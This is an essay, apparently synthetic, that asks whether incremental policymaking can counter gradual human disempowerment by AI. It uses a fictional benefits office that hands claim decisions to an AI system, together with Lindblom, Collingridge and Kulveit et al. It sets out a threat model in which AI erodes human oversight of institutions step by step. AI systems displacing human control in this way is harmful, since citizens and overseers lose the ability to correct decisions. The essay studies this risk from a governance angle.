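# Can incremental policymaking govern a drift toward human disempowerment by AI?

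## Policy by small steps and the gradual loss of human control

Incremental policymaking means changing existing policy in small steps and revising each step based on its results. Most democratic governments work this way most of the time. A finance ministry changes a tax rate by a point, or a regulator adds a condition to a licence, and each checks the results before making another change. The alternative is comprehensive policymaking, in which officials first set goals, then compare all the main options against them and adopt a whole plan.

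Gradual disempowerment is a loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces people in many small steps, without a sudden takeover. Any one replacement may be harmless or even welcome. The researchers who forecast it worry about the drift, the cumulative movement of control away from people. If people can lose control this way, it matters a good deal whether incremental policy can help them keep it.

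A fictional public office decides claims for disability benefit. It buys an AI system to advise its caseworkers on whether a claim meets the rules. The advice is good, so two years later the system also drafts the decision letters, which caseworkers read and sign. Two years after that, the system decides most claims by itself, and a small remaining staff deals with complaints. Nothing in this example is exotic, and no one at the office ever voted to take people out of benefit decisions.

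### Lindblom's root and branch

The classic defence of small steps is the article *The Science of 'Muddling Through'*, by the Yale political scientist Charles Lindblom (1959). He imagines two ways an official could make policy on inflation.

One way to make policy is to start with values. An official ranks everything at stake by importance (full employment, reasonable profits, the safety of small savings, the avoidance of a stock market crash) and works out how much of each is worth giving up for a given amount of any other. The official then lists all possible policies, including ones as drastic as abolishing prices and markets, uses economic theory to compare them all, and picks the one that yields the most value.

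The other way begins with a simple aim, keeping prices level, which the official may temper with a concern for jobs. The official sets other aims aside for now and considers the few options that come to mind, most of them familiar from past arguments. No theory is precise enough to predict how they will turn out, so the official looks at what similar small steps did before. One option offers steadier prices at some risk to employment, and another offers the reverse. In picking between them, the official decides what to do and what to value at the same time. The result will be only partly satisfactory, so the official expects to repeat the process indefinitely.

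Lindblom's name for the first way is the rational-comprehensive or "root" method, because it starts from fundamentals each time. The second is the "branch" method, which grows outward from wherever policy already stands. "Incrementalism" became the usual label, though according to the encyclopedia entry *Incrementalism* Lindblom's own term in 1959 was successive limited comparison. The article lists five differences between the methods, and for the inflation official they come out like this:

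| | Root method | Branch method |
|---|---|---|
| Values | The official ranks jobs, profits and savings before looking at any policy | The official finds out what matters most while comparing actual policies |
| Means and ends | Ends come first, and the official then looks for means | The official chooses both at once, since every option is already some mix of stable prices and jobs |
| Test of a good policy | It is the best means to the ranked ends | People with different aims agree on it |
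| Scope of analysis | Every important factor and every option | A few familiar options; the official knowingly leaves out some outcomes, alternatives and values |
| Use of theory | Heavy reliance on the theory of prices | Reliance on the record of similar past steps |

### Why full comparison fails, and how small steps correct errors

Lindblom thinks nobody can follow the root method on a complex problem, partly because it requires too much knowledge. His example, in the section *Non-Comprehensive Analysis (4b)*, is the soil bank, a US scheme of the 1950s that paid farmers to take land out of crops. An official planning it would have to foresee how changed farm incomes affect the move to the cities, how that move affects family ties, how looser family ties affect social security, and how all of this affects taxes. The official would also have to foresee how crop prices affect foreign markets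 and, through them, relations with the Soviet Union.

Lindblom (1961), in *Decision-Making in Taxation and Expenditures*, made the same case about the US federal budget, then about $70 billion. The budget document ran to 2,000 pages and the printed committee hearings to many thousands more. Lindblom doubted that any person or committee could know the budget well enough to make the thousands of comparisons an overview requires. Dividing the work among subcommittees helps only partly, because someone at the top must still fit the parts together, the sensible divisions keep changing, and each subcommittee develops its own aims. In his view, some problems are so far beyond human capacity that tossing a coin is more rational than trying to reason them through completely.

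People also disagree about what policy is for, and elections do not settle the matter. Voters who back a winning candidate may not share that candidate's view on a particular issue, and most budget choices never come up in a campaign. Without agreed objectives, the root method offers no standard for a good policy. The branch method can still use agreement on the policy itself, a standard Lindblom sets out under the heading *The Test of 'Good' Policy (3b)*. On one account, Congress kept extending old age insurance because liberals wanted stronger federal welfare programmes and conservatives wanted to weaken union demands for private pensions, so the two sides could agree on the policy without agreeing on its purpose.

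Small steps also make mistakes survivable, for four reasons Lindblom gives in the section headed *Succession of Comparisons (5b)*. Earlier steps show what similar steps will probably do. Officials don't have to make predictions beyond anyone's knowledge, because no step has to be final. Each new step lets them test the predictions they made for the last one. And they can often correct an error faster than if policy moved in large, widely spaced jumps. An official choosing between two versions of juvenile court procedure can therefore rely on the results of past changes in procedure, without a theory of why young people commit crimes.

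The manager of the benefits office is in this position at the start. The manager does not need to know what AI will do to the welfare state, and can simply try the advice system with one team for six months, compare that team's mistakes and waiting times with those of the other teams, and switch the system off if the results are bad. This is a sound way to make such a choice, and a comprehensive plan would probably do no better.

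The method seems less suitable as the steps accumulate, because each comparison is with the present. By the time the manager considers letting the system decide claims, it already drafts the letters, and the all-human office of four years earlier is no longer among the options. Agreement also comes easily. The finance ministry likes the savings, claimants' groups like the faster payments, and the caseworkers are glad to see the backlog shrink. All of them may be right about this step, but their agreement is poor evidence about who will control benefit decisions after five more like it.

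### Watchdogs and mutual adjustment

Lindblom had a partial answer to this worry. Officials who use the branch method leave important things out on purpose. In the section headed *Relevance as Well as Realism*, he argues that they can do this because of a division of labour in which every value that one agency neglects is a major concern of at least one other. Each interest then has a "watchdog", which can repair damage or prevent it.

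Lindblom's example is the distribution of income in the United States, which no part of the government plans as a whole. It results from farm groups, unions, school boards, tax authorities, and housing and health agencies all pushing for what they want and responding to one another. A problem that one body ignores becomes central for another. Small steps help here too, because each group can roughly predict what the others will do next and can still repair the harm from what they did last.

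In 1959 Lindblom wrote of "mutual adjustment", later called partisan mutual adjustment, in which many groups coordinate without a central planner by defending their own interests and responding to one another. Wikisum's summary of *The Intelligence of Democracy*, Lindblom's 1965 book on the subject, compares this to pedestrians who pass each other on the right although nobody tells them to. According to Blokland's *Charles Lindblom on the Market, Elites, Inequality and our Inability to Think*, Lindblom claimed that this process yields more rational, balanced and legitimate policy than a centrally led system. Many of these ideas had become almost commonplace by the 1980s and 1990s, though Blokland suspects that more people cite the books than read them.

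In his 1959 article, Lindblom admits that some watchdogs are weak and that an agency may destroy a value before anyone can act to protect it. In the section headed *Successive Comparison as a System*, he concedes that the method has no built-in safeguard for all relevant values. It may also lead officials to overlook excellent policies merely because no earlier step pointed to them. He adds that under this method, as under its rivals, policies "will continue to be as foolish as they are wise". Critics of incrementalism have pressed these points much harder.

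At the benefits office, the union defends jobs, claimants' groups defend payments, and the public auditor monitors spending. It is much less clear whether anyone defends human control over decisions for its own sake. The union might accept automation in return for generous redundancy terms, and claimants' groups might prefer it if payments came sooner and with fewer mistakes.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

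Most research on catastrophic risk from AI has dealt with deliberate misuse, or with an AI system that suddenly acts against the people who built it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their own institutions without either. Their paper, which appeared in January 2025, rests on six claims:

1. Large systems such as governments and markets respond to what people do, and at present they broadly deliver what people want. Nothing about them guarantees this.
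2. Two things keep them that way. People steer them deliberately, for instance by voting and by choosing what to buy, and the systems cannot run without human labour and thought.
3. If the systems come to need people less, both of these weaken, and outcomes may move away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards results that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than humans did.
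5. The systems depend on one another, so a failure in one of the three (economy, state, culture) can make the others worse.
6. If they fail together, people end up disempowered, meaning that they can no longer command resources or influence outcomes in any meaningful way. At the extreme they could not keep themselves alive.

Much of the argument depends on the second claim. Kulveit and colleagues apply "alignment", a word AI researchers usually use for AI systems, to institutions as well. They call an institution aligned to the degree that it satisfies what humans want. Explicit alignment comes from acts that people intend as steering, such as votes, strikes, boycotts and lawsuits. Implicit alignment comes from the institution's need for people. US consumer spending is around 70% of GDP and pay for labour around 60%, so the economy consists largely of people making things for other people,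 most of whom have money to spend because somebody needs their work. States similarly need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and governments that needed educated workers and willing soldiers had reasons to build schools and widen political rights.

In the benefits office, the explicit part is that legislators write the rules, claimants can appeal, and a minister has to answer questions. The implicit part is the several hundred caseworkers. They live among the claimants and can interpret a badly drafted rule sensibly, and if an instruction is cruel enough, some of them will refuse it or call a journalist. Once the system decides most claims, the same instruction can be carried out by changing the software. Every formal right remains, but the minister now depends on the office's technical staff to explain why a claim failed, and if the reasoning is too complex for them to review, they may need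 another AI system to help explain it.

Implicit alignment is easy to overlook because, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, nobody has ever seen its absence. The closest their paper comes to a test case is the rentier state, a government that lives mainly on revenue such as oil money and so depends less on taxing its citizens. Such governments can become more independent of the people they rule. This gives limited support to the claim that dependence matters, because oil money replaces taxes but not the work of police officers and clerks. Rentier states therefore show what happens when one form of dependence loosens while the others stay in place.

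According to the paper, competition pushes the small steps in the same direction, whereas changes in random directions would mostly cancel out. If AI is good enough, a firm that insists on close human oversight will lose business to one that does not. A state that keeps humans in its defence planning may fear falling behind one that has stopped. Managers who resist are replaced by others who go along. In this account, all this can happen without anyone wanting the final result, and without the AI systems wanting anything.

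### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off, perhaps better off than ever, while their share of influence shrinks. Labour's share of income might fall towards zero while GDP is high and people live comfortably on capital income, redistribution or a basic income. For culture, they draw a comparison with the Indigenous peoples of North America, whose artists in some ways produce more elaborate and more widely known work than before, even though their cultures are marginal in the states where they live.

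Absolute disempowerment means that people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy around them is rich. This could happen if AI systems outcompeted humans for land, energy and raw materials, or if supply chains for human necessities decayed because humans had become minor customers.

Relative disempowerment would not produce the hardship and angry headlines that usually prompt governments to correct a policy. Suppose the benefits office settles claims in a day, with fewer errors and somewhat higher payments, but no claimant, caseworker or minister can any longer change how it decides. That is relative disempowerment, yet a satisfaction survey would probably show improvement. The hardship and headlines would arrive only with absolute disempowerment, and by then the people who wanted a correction might lack the means to make one.

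In 2024, Atoosa Kasirzadeh put forward the "accumulative" hypothesis, in which AI-related harms slowly build up and erode economic and political structures until a triggering event pushes the weakened society into irreversible collapse. Kulveit and colleagues cite it as related work, but in their own scenario humans could keep gradually losing control without any such event.

### Two senses of "incremental"

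The phrase "incremental AI development" in the subtitle of the Kulveit paper describes how the technology advances, through a series of modest improvements rather than a single leap. Lindblom's incremental policy describes how governments respond, or make decisions generally. Either can occur without the other. AI could advance suddenly while legislatures continue to amend laws in small steps, or a legislature could pass one sweeping statute about a technology that is improving gradually.

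Incremental policy is not necessarily a safe response to a gradual loss of human control just because both happen in small steps. We can infer little from the size of the steps about how quickly they follow one another, and even less about whether anyone can reverse them. A gradual loss of control also would not prove that incremental policy was to blame, or that a grand plan would have prevented it.

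The two are connected, though, because a public body takes a small policy step whenever it hands work to AI. At each stage, the benefits office did what Lindblom's official would do. It compared a familiar option with a slightly different one, looked at the results and moved on. Within the state, incremental policymaking is therefore both a possible remedy for the drift and one of the ways it could happen.

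### What small-step policy would have to manage

The drift is a forecast based on argument, and nobody has measured it. The paper's main long-run statistic, the labour share of US GDP, gives no sign of the predicted loss, since the paper itself describes that share as remarkably stable for over a century. The paper leaves open how to tell AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence, and beyond what thresholds that influence is in serious danger. The claim that institutions serve people partly because they need people seems well founded. The claims that AI will remove most of that need, and that nothing else will take its place, are far more speculative, and people have raised serious objections to them. The paper also predicts that the loss will be hard to recognise in advance, which may be true but makes the forecast harder to check.

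The question remains whether ordinary government could cope if the forecast were even partly right. Lindblom's case for small steps depends on officials seeing results, correcting mistakes quickly and having watchdogs to catch what they miss. The University of Utah's *Muddling Through*, a set of teaching notes on his article, recommends building measures of success and review points into a programme and keeping future options open. Applied to the drift, these conditions become five tests.

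1. Can small-step policy notice the drift? Correction starts when somebody sees a bad result, and in the benefits office the usual results get better at every stage. To see the loss, the office would need a baseline, a fixed past level with which to compare the present. One candidate is the share of claims that a person really decided before the first system arrived.

2. Can it keep pace? A trial, a review and an amended rule all take time. If the office moves from drafting to deciding before the auditor has reported on drafting, the report will describe an arrangement that no longer exists.

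3. Can it add the steps up? One office that automates its letters is a local matter. If every benefits office, tax office and licensing authority does the same, the total may be large even though no single watchdog had grounds to object to any part of it.

4. Can it undo a step? Reversibility is how cheaply and quickly officials can undo a step once they see that it does harm. After the first stage, undoing it means switching off a program. After the third it means recruiting and training several hundred caseworkers, at a time when few people remain who know how to decide a claim by hand.

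5. Can it stay able to act? The other four tests assume legislators, judges, officials and voters who can still make a correction stick. Suppose a committee wants to return benefit decisions to people, and its own staff rely on AI systems to tell them what the law is, what the change would cost and how to draft it. The committee can still vote, but much of the judgement behind the vote would no longer be its own.

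## Testing whether small steps suit the problem

Those five tests set out what a government would have to manage. A more general dispute, about which problems suit small steps, began within five years of Lindblom's article and has run for about sixty years. The participants argued about budgets, pesticides, power stations and Moon rockets, and hardly any of them were thinking about AI. That helps, because nobody had the drift in mind when picking the conditions that suit small steps.

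*Assessing incrementalism* (2011), a review of the theory half a century on, quotes a 1953 definition of a small step from Lindblom and the political scientist Robert Dahl. It covers small adjustments to present arrangements, and also larger ones if officials know their consequences about as well as those of changing nothing. Whether a step counts as small therefore depends partly on how well officials know its consequences. Doubling a familiar payment could count as incremental, but letting software decide benefit claims might not, even if it takes one line in a regulation.

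Organisation theorists had come to treat complexity as a reason for small steps, reasoning that the less anyone understands a problem, the less they should try to plan. Lustick (1980), in *Explaining the Variable Utility of Disjointed Incrementalism*, thought this was only sometimes right. (The steps are "disjointed" because many separate bodies take them without a common plan.) Lustick drew from the logic of muddling through itself four conditions under which small steps lose some of their value, and used them to help explain why fairly centralised, planned organisations develop in certain complex settings. That value is relative to the alternatives, so a government that finds small steps failing still has to ask what would do better. For the drift toward disempowerment, the alternative is usually a plan that rests on forecasts nobody can check.

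### Satisfactory results and a stable problem

Yehezkel Dror, an Israeli political scientist, asked in a 1964 reply to Lindblom whether muddling through was science or inertia. Dror thought small steps were adequate if present policies gave broadly satisfactory results, and if both the problem and the means of dealing with it stayed much the same from one step to the next. If present policies are bad, slight improvements still leave them bad. If the problem has changed, past steps are poor evidence about it. And if a new means appears, such as a vaccine against a disease that officials used to manage by quarantine, the best option may have no precedent.

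Dror's condition that results be satisfactory depends on which results policymakers count. The benefits office settles claims faster and makes fewer errors, so a manager who followed Dror would continue with small steps. Under relative disempowerment, that could be a mistake. If the office had also counted the decisions that a caseworker or a minister could still change, it might have found its results unsatisfactory years earlier.

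Continuity is a harder test for the office to pass, because the problem changes when the system moves from advising to deciding, even though the statistics stay the same. While the system only advises, the manager mainly needs to know whether the advice is accurate, and can check by comparing a sample of it with the judgement of experienced staff. Once the system decides, the manager also needs to know who can make it decide differently, and years of accurate advice are no evidence about that.

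The drift may also weaken the means of correcting it. A legislature that wants to fix a failing service relies on inspectors, auditors, courts and people who know the work. Most problems don't weaken these; a polluted river, for example, does not reduce the number of river inspectors. The drift, if it is real, would weaken some of them while the legislature was still using them, because the AI system replaces the people who know how to decide a claim.

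Defenders of small steps have a good answer on continuity, because a comprehensive plan also goes out of date when a problem keeps changing, and officials need longer to rewrite it. Small steps may also add up to large effects, as Genus and Stirling point out about Lindblom's modest adjustments in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. A changing problem therefore favours small steps over a fixed plan, provided that officials see the results of one step before the problem changes again. If the results arrive later, officials are correcting an earlier version of the problem, and keeping the correction small doesn't help them much.

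### Policies that fail below a minimum size

In *Nonincremental Policy Making*, Schulman (1975) wrote that much of political science assumed governments hand out policy in pieces, in proportion to influence or publicised need. Schulman argued that some policies are indivisible and that the discipline's usual tools are largely unsuited to them. Schulman's example was crewed space exploration.

Spaceflight shows that a policy can have a minimum size. A welfare programme on half its budget still helps many claimants, but a Moon programme on half the money it needs might produce only a launch site and a partly tested rocket. Officials would learn little from these about whether the whole programme was worth doing, and they would have no result to correct.

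Even so, the American programme took many small steps. NASA flew single astronauts in its Mercury capsules, then pairs in Gemini, before Apollo took anyone to the Moon, and its engineers learned from each flight. Congress voted the money year by year, but it could not usefully settle for a much smaller programme with the same aim. The example therefore supports only the narrower claim that some aims need a large commitment at the start, and that people can still work towards them by trial and error.

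The drift can be divided into small steps, since it happens one office at a time, but it is less clear that the response can be. Suppose the legislature wants people to keep control of the welfare system and orders one benefits office to leave decisions with its caseworkers. If the tax authority, the appeals body and most employers have already automated, the caseworkers will be deciding claims on evidence assembled by machines, and machines will also hear the appeals. A firm that keeps close human oversight on its own has a similar problem, given the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

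Some protections may therefore work only if a minimum number of offices, firms or countries adopt them together. Nobody knows what that number is, and for some protections it may be one. If an office requires a named official to answer for every refused claim, its claimants gain something whatever other offices do. This is the least settled of all the conditions, and the minimum will probably differ between protections.

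### What a trial can teach

In a 1979 article, *Thinking Big, Thinking Small, and Not Thinking at All*, Goodin and Waldner attacked Lindblom's preference for past experience over theory. They argued that the people running a small trial learn nothing from it unless they have a theory of what they are testing. Without one, they can't say what to measure, how long to wait, whether the trial caused a change, or whether a good result in one place would hold in a hundred.

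In this light, the six-month trial at the benefits office is nearly worthless as a test of human control, though it was a fair test of mistakes and waiting times. The harm at issue is what happens when nobody can decide a claim by hand. The trial cannot show that harm while it has comparison teams, because they work without the system and so give the office a reserve of people who can still do the job. Removing those teams would end the trial, so a longer trial of the same kind would be no better.

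A trial may not need much theory, though. In the 1870s American beekeepers noticed that their bees were dying after farmers began to use chemical pesticides, but fruit growers doubted that the pesticides were to blame. *Averting Catastrophe* (Morone and Woodhouse, 1988) describes how early entomologists settled the matter by enclosing a tree and its bees in netting, spraying as usual, and finding that a high percentage of the bees died. By the 1890s agricultural advisers were telling growers to wait until the trees had finished blossoming, and the growers quickly did so. Nobody involved had a general theory of what poisons do to an ecosystem, but the entomologists could run the test because they had a guess about the cause, a way to isolate it, and a result that anyone could count.

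So Goodin and Waldner are right that a trial needs an idea behind it, but the idea can be modest. The benefits office could start from the guess that caseworkers who stop deciding claims lose the ability to spot a badly drafted rule. It could then give old rules with known faults to a team that has used the system for three years and to one that has never used it, and count how many faults each team catches. This small, cheap trial would be in Lindblom's spirit and would give some evidence about control. Officials are unlikely to run it without such a guess, because their usual comparison of costs and errors wouldn't lead them to it.

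### The Collingridge dilemma

Even a well-designed trial may come at a bad time. David Collingridge, a British scholar who studied the social control of technology, gave the standard account of this problem in 1980, and it is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, a government could still change its course, but nobody knows enough about the harm to justify doing so. By the time the harm is apparent, "control has become costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote him.

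*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on how the dilemma has worked out in practice, explains the common cause of the two halves. Many effects of a technology show up only after people have used it widely and rearranged their work around it, and that rearrangement creates groups with an interest in keeping the technology. The benefits also tend to be immediate, concrete and limited to particular people, while the harms tend to be delayed, diffuse and collective, so the supporters organise first.

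In the first year, the manager at the benefits office could easily have turned down the advice system but had no reason to. Four years later there might be a reason, but by then the finance ministry has spent the savings, claimants expect an answer within days, and the supplier has a contract to defend.

Collingridge also described a trap he called the hedging circle. Energy planners expect demand to grow, so they build extra power stations just in case. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, demand grows, and the planners conclude that their forecast was right. Something like this could happen with staff. If managers expect a system to take over claims, they stop training new caseworkers. A few years later the office is short of people who can do the work, so automation looks necessary, and the managers conclude that they were right to expect it.

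Collingridge proposed that governments stop relying on foresight. If nobody can tell which decisions will prove mistaken, he argued, governments should prefer the ones that are cheap to correct. He called the cost of correcting a mistaken decision its "control cost". He also favoured decisions that are insensitive to error, where people can find and remedy a mistake quickly and the mistake makes little difference to the final result. In practice this means keeping fixed costs low, keeping several technical options open at once, and building many small units instead of a few very large ones, even if that sacrifices some economies of scale. It also means avoiding decisions that governments cannot take incrementally.

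That last piece of advice puts Collingridge at odds with Schulman. Collingridge's own list of inflexible technologies includes the US space shuttle, alongside nuclear power, system-built tower blocks and large irrigation schemes. He advised governments to avoid such commitments, but according to Schulman some pursuits cannot be divided into smaller steps. Genus and Stirling, who are sympathetic to Collingridge, note that climate change seems to call for urgent and very broad change. They concede that this remains in tension with incrementalism, although small steps sometimes add up to a transformation. If some part of the response to the drift has a minimum size, Collingridge's advice could lead a government to avoid the step it needs.

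His warning signs can also mislead when applied to AI. He looked for long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on special infrastructure. The data centres behind an AI system fit that description, but the benefits office doesn't own them. It uses a program that it can install in weeks, pay for by the claim and switch off in an afternoon. By all four signs, this is a flexible technology. But the expensive part of going back is replacing the caseworkers, which none of the signs covers. The broader idea of control cost includes this expense, if the manager counts the staff as well as the software.

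Research on path dependence, the way early choices constrain later ones, poses a deeper challenge to the assumption that a government can retrace small steps. *Assessing incrementalism* lists reversibility among five assumptions beneath Lindblom's theory and reports that this research has put it in doubt. The political scientist Paul Pierson notes that relatively small events may have large consequences and that some courses of action become "virtually impossible to reverse" once introduced. This doesn't show that any particular use of AI is irreversible, because that depends on what the office keeps in reserve.

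### How often regulators have caught up

Regulation plainly isn't hopeless, though the dilemma would make it so if taken literally. Morone and Woodhouse, who had both worked for Lindblom at Yale, set out to explain why the United States had suffered no catastrophe from its risky civilian technologies despite decades of warnings and some close calls. They expected to find that regulators had done their job badly, but instead found "a surprisingly intelligent process", though an incomplete one.

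They begin with four features of a problem that make plain trial and error dangerous. A trial may affect a very large area, even the whole planet. Its effects may be irreversible, as when a poisoned aquifer takes centuries to recover. Evidence of the error may come late. Persuasive evidence against the pesticide DDT took about 25 years to emerge, and evidence against lead and asbestos took longer. Finally, there may be too many sources of risk to watch, as when American industry was using more than 60,000 chemicals.

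Pesticides have all four features to some degree, and people still learned, though the long delays slowed them. In the winter of 1925–26, British newspapers ran nearly a thousand articles, cartoons and editorials about arsenic on American apples. The British government threatened an embargo, and American exporters cleaned up their fruit. Later generations of pesticide broke down faster in the environment. In 1970, residues of DDT and similar chemicals in American food came uncomfortably close to the accepted limit. By the 1980s, the expected daily intake of malathion, one of the newer pesticides, was below 1% of its limit. This is about as good a case as defenders of small steps could ask for, since the method worked on a problem that seemed unsuited to it.

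One episode went less well, and it resembles the drift more closely than the others do. Farmers suspected almost from the start that the new insecticides might damage the soil. A few early tests gave grounds for concern, and an 1891 magazine warned of "what in the aggregate must be a danger worthy of serious thought", but more reassuring tests got wider publicity. Use kept growing because farmers could see the immediate result, a bigger usable crop. By the 1920s, repeated spraying had raised the arsenic in some orchards' soil to more than forty times the natural level, and young trees were dying.

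Even there, the trees eventually died, and orchard owners noticed. Every correction in the pesticide story began with a visible injury, such as dead bees, and someone with a reason to complain about it. It is much less clear what the visible injury would be in a benefits office where claimants get their money sooner. Morone and Woodhouse restrict their study to physical threats to health, safety and the environment. They mention the unions' fear that industrial robots would cost people their jobs and call such issues important, but leave them out. Their record of success therefore provides little direct evidence about a loss of control.

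Their repairs to trial and error may carry over better than their record does. They found American regulators using five strategies, usually in a half-developed form:

- guarding against the worst outcomes and limiting the damage if they happen;
- erring on the side of caution while the risk is uncertain;
- testing in advance so as not to wait for experience;
- setting priorities among too many risks;
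- learning from mistakes as they appear.

Only the last of these is plain muddling through. Woodhouse and Collingridge later wrote of "intelligent trial and error", and the phrase suits the whole list. The approach also partly answers the standing complaints that incrementalism has no goals, favours the status quo, fits only a limited range of problems and undervalues analysis. An official who tests in advance is doing analysis, and one who guards against a named disaster has a goal. The office could keep a tenth of its claims with human caseworkers before anyone has proved the need, which would combine caution with damage limitation at a modest and known cost.

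Whether such measures suffice depends on the kind of risk. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews about forty years of experience, mostly with environmental, health and safety risks, and finds that regulators have done best where a new technology does harm in familiar ways. A new kind of engine, for example, still burns fuel and emits gases that chemists understand. Governments let millions of dirty cars onto the roads before they made manufacturers clean them up, but they knew what to measure, and regulation did catch up. The article adds that this counts as success only if the environment can withstand the damage done in the meantime.

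Nuclear power, which Collingridge considered the clearest case of his dilemma, has also turned out better than he feared, for other reasons. Reactors are complicated and serious accidents are rare, so people learn about the risks slowly. But there are few plants, technically competent organisations run them, and engineers can build in several layers of protection. The worst American accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, exposed the public to so little radiation that the projected number of deaths is zero. Chernobyl, which had a dangerous design and was run recklessly, shows that these layers of protection are necessary.

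The same article describes three kinds of risk that governments have managed with more difficulty and dispute: those with a newly identified cause, those that depend heavily on how people and institutions respond to a technology, and those that come from a diffuse, expanding and poorly defined capability. The drift fits all three descriptions. Kulveit and colleagues set out its mechanism only in 2025, its harm would come through the choices of managers, voters and ministers, and nobody can list everything that AI might be used for. The drift also lacks the advantages of nuclear power, because the decisions to hand over work are scattered among a vast number of offices and firms with no special competence in judging them. This is probably the strongest reason to doubt that regulators will catch up with the drift as they did with exhaust fumes. However, the argument rests on classifying the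 drift with other risks that the article calls difficult, not impossible, to manage.

### What remains of Lindblom's method

If the drift fails several of these conditions, that does not justify going back to comprehensive planning, because a government that finds small steps inadequate is no better able to compare every option for the future of human control over AI. In the anniversary essay *Incrementalism: Dead yet Flourishing* (2015), Stanford political scientist Jonathan Bendor separates Lindblom's case against comparing every option from the case for small steps. Bendor judges that the case against full comparison has grown stronger since 1959, because there is now better evidence on both the limits of individual thinking and the effect of conflicting preferences.

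Incrementalism has almost vanished as a complete strategy for making decisions. Bendor calls the original article "a spent intellectual force", even though it had more than 8,000 citations by 2014. But he identifies three main parts of the strategy that are thriving, especially in applied fields such as computer science and operations research: searching close to the present position, adapting repeatedly in the light of results, and using many minds at once. People who use them often also borrow from the rival method, for example by calculating the best of the available options. Amitai Etzioni's "mixed scanning", which combines broad surveys with small steps, was an early proposal for a hybrid.

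A government can therefore keep the parts of incrementalism that work against the drift and replace the ones that don't. Considering only options close to the current arrangement does the most damage, because that is how the all-human office dropped out of the comparison. The manager can fix this fairly easily by putting the original arrangement back on the list at every review, whether or not anyone expects to choose it. Repeated adaptation is almost always worth keeping, as long as someone measures human control along with cost and speed.

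The value of having many watchdogs, as Lindblom describes them, depends on their thinking differently. If a union, an auditor and a ministry all consult the same AI system, they may well miss the same thing. Long before AI, Lindblom came to think that business had far too much weight among the watchdogs.

### The verdict on the drift

The table applies the conditions to the drift. Every verdict depends on the forecast being at least partly right. If AI never replaces much of the human work that institutions rely on, ordinary small-step policy will probably be enough, and most of the middle two columns will not matter.

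| Condition for small steps to work | Does the drift meet it? | Confidence in the verdict | Evidence that would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present results are broadly satisfactory | Yes for speed and accuracy; unknown for human control | Medium | A direct measure of control that holds steady, or falls, as services improve |
| The problem stays much the same between steps | Mostly no, since the issue moves from accuracy to who can change decisions | Medium | Offices that leave AI in an advisory role for many years |
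| The means of correction stay available | Doubtful, because automation may remove the people who know the work | Medium | Heavily automated offices whose staff can still take the work back |
| A small protective step does some good by itself | Sometimes; it varies with the protection | Low | Comparisons of offices or firms that kept human decisions alone with groups that did so together |
| A small trial can reveal the harm | Not the usual trial of cost and error; a trial designed around control might | Medium | A small trial that correctly predicts what happens after full adoption |
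| The harm shows while correction is still cheap | Probably not | Medium | Late-stage automation that an office reverses quickly and at modest cost |
| The harm follows a familiar route that regulators can monitor | No | Fairly high | An agreed early sign of lost control, as countable as a pollutant |
| Many independent minds look for errors | Largely yes today; less so if they come to rely on the same AI systems | Low | Audits of how often watchdogs using AI overlook the same faults |

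## Measuring human control and noticing a slow decline

American regulators could deal with DDT partly because chemists could measure it in food, but human control has no unit of measurement. A government that wants to know whether people are losing influence has to find measurable indicators that probably change with influence, choose a baseline for them, and decide how large a drop should cause concern.

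Kulveit and colleagues suggest indicators to investigate for the economy, culture and the state. They warn that many of these systems have no outside reference point for judging how well they serve people. The table lists most of the suggested indicators alongside the data available in 2026.

| Proposed indicator | Data in 2026, and who collects them | What the data miss |
|---|---|---|
| **Economy:** labour's share of GDP | National statistical offices, regularly | Who makes the decisions |
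| AI's share of GDP, separate from labour and capital | No separate category in standard national accounts | Almost everything |
| Major company decisions made mainly by AI; AI spending that nobody supervises | Scattered studies, many by AI companies of their own customers and staff | Most firms, and how much each decision matters |
| Wealth in AI-heavy and in human-centred industries | Company accounts and official industry statistics | An agreed line between the two |
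| **Culture:** share of popular content made mainly by people | Estimates by researchers and firms that use detection software | Work that people and AI made together |
| How common and how deep relationships with AI are | Surveys, and AI companies' analyses of conversations | Life outside the chat window |
| AI's power to persuade and to move people emotionally | Tests by AI companies and academics | Effects over months of ordinary use |
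| **State:** complexity of legislation | Published statutes, which anyone can analyse | Whether legislators understand them |
| AI's role in law, policymaking and security | Public registers of government AI systems in some countries | How far officials lean on the advice; most security uses |
| Whether democratic mechanisms still change outcomes | Expert ratings of democracies | Sound procedures with borrowed judgement |

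Official statistics are best for the measures least connected to human control, but the data that measure control most directly come mostly from the companies that sell AI.

### The missing white-collar jobs

Labour's share of GDP has the longest record, but it has barely moved in a century and covers the whole economy. If AI is displacing people, the effect should show up earlier in particular occupations.

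In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the nonprofit RAISE US published a report on office careers called *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. According to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), the researchers extended the 2005–2019 growth path of US white-collar employment to the present. The US would have about 33.4 million white-collar jobs on that path but has about 31.9 million, a shortfall of 1.5 million, or between 4 and 5%. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs.

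According to the researchers, the workers are missing because employers hired fewer people, not because they laid people off. For *Working with AI* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, interviewed people at 58 companies that use Claude, and they also described few layoffs but reduced hiring. A layoff produces a redundancy notice, a union meeting and perhaps a newspaper story, but none of these happens when a manager decides not to advertise a vacancy. The benefits office could lose half its caseworkers this way over ten years without anyone having a grievance to report.

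It is unclear how much of the shortfall is due to AI. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the unwinding of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes. The size of the shortfall also depends on which years are used to fit the growth path.

The report's figures on entry-level jobs have a different baseline problem. In industries that use AI widely, the share of job postings open to beginners was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while in the broader economy it hardly changed. The comparison between industries is useful, but the average includes the year being measured, so any decline that year lowers the baseline and makes the fall look smaller.

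The statistics may miss some gains as well. Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn't keeping up with jobs* warns that the usual categories can miss work that new technologies create. *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (Monroe, 2026) describes the data US federal agencies collect that are relevant to AI in the workplace.

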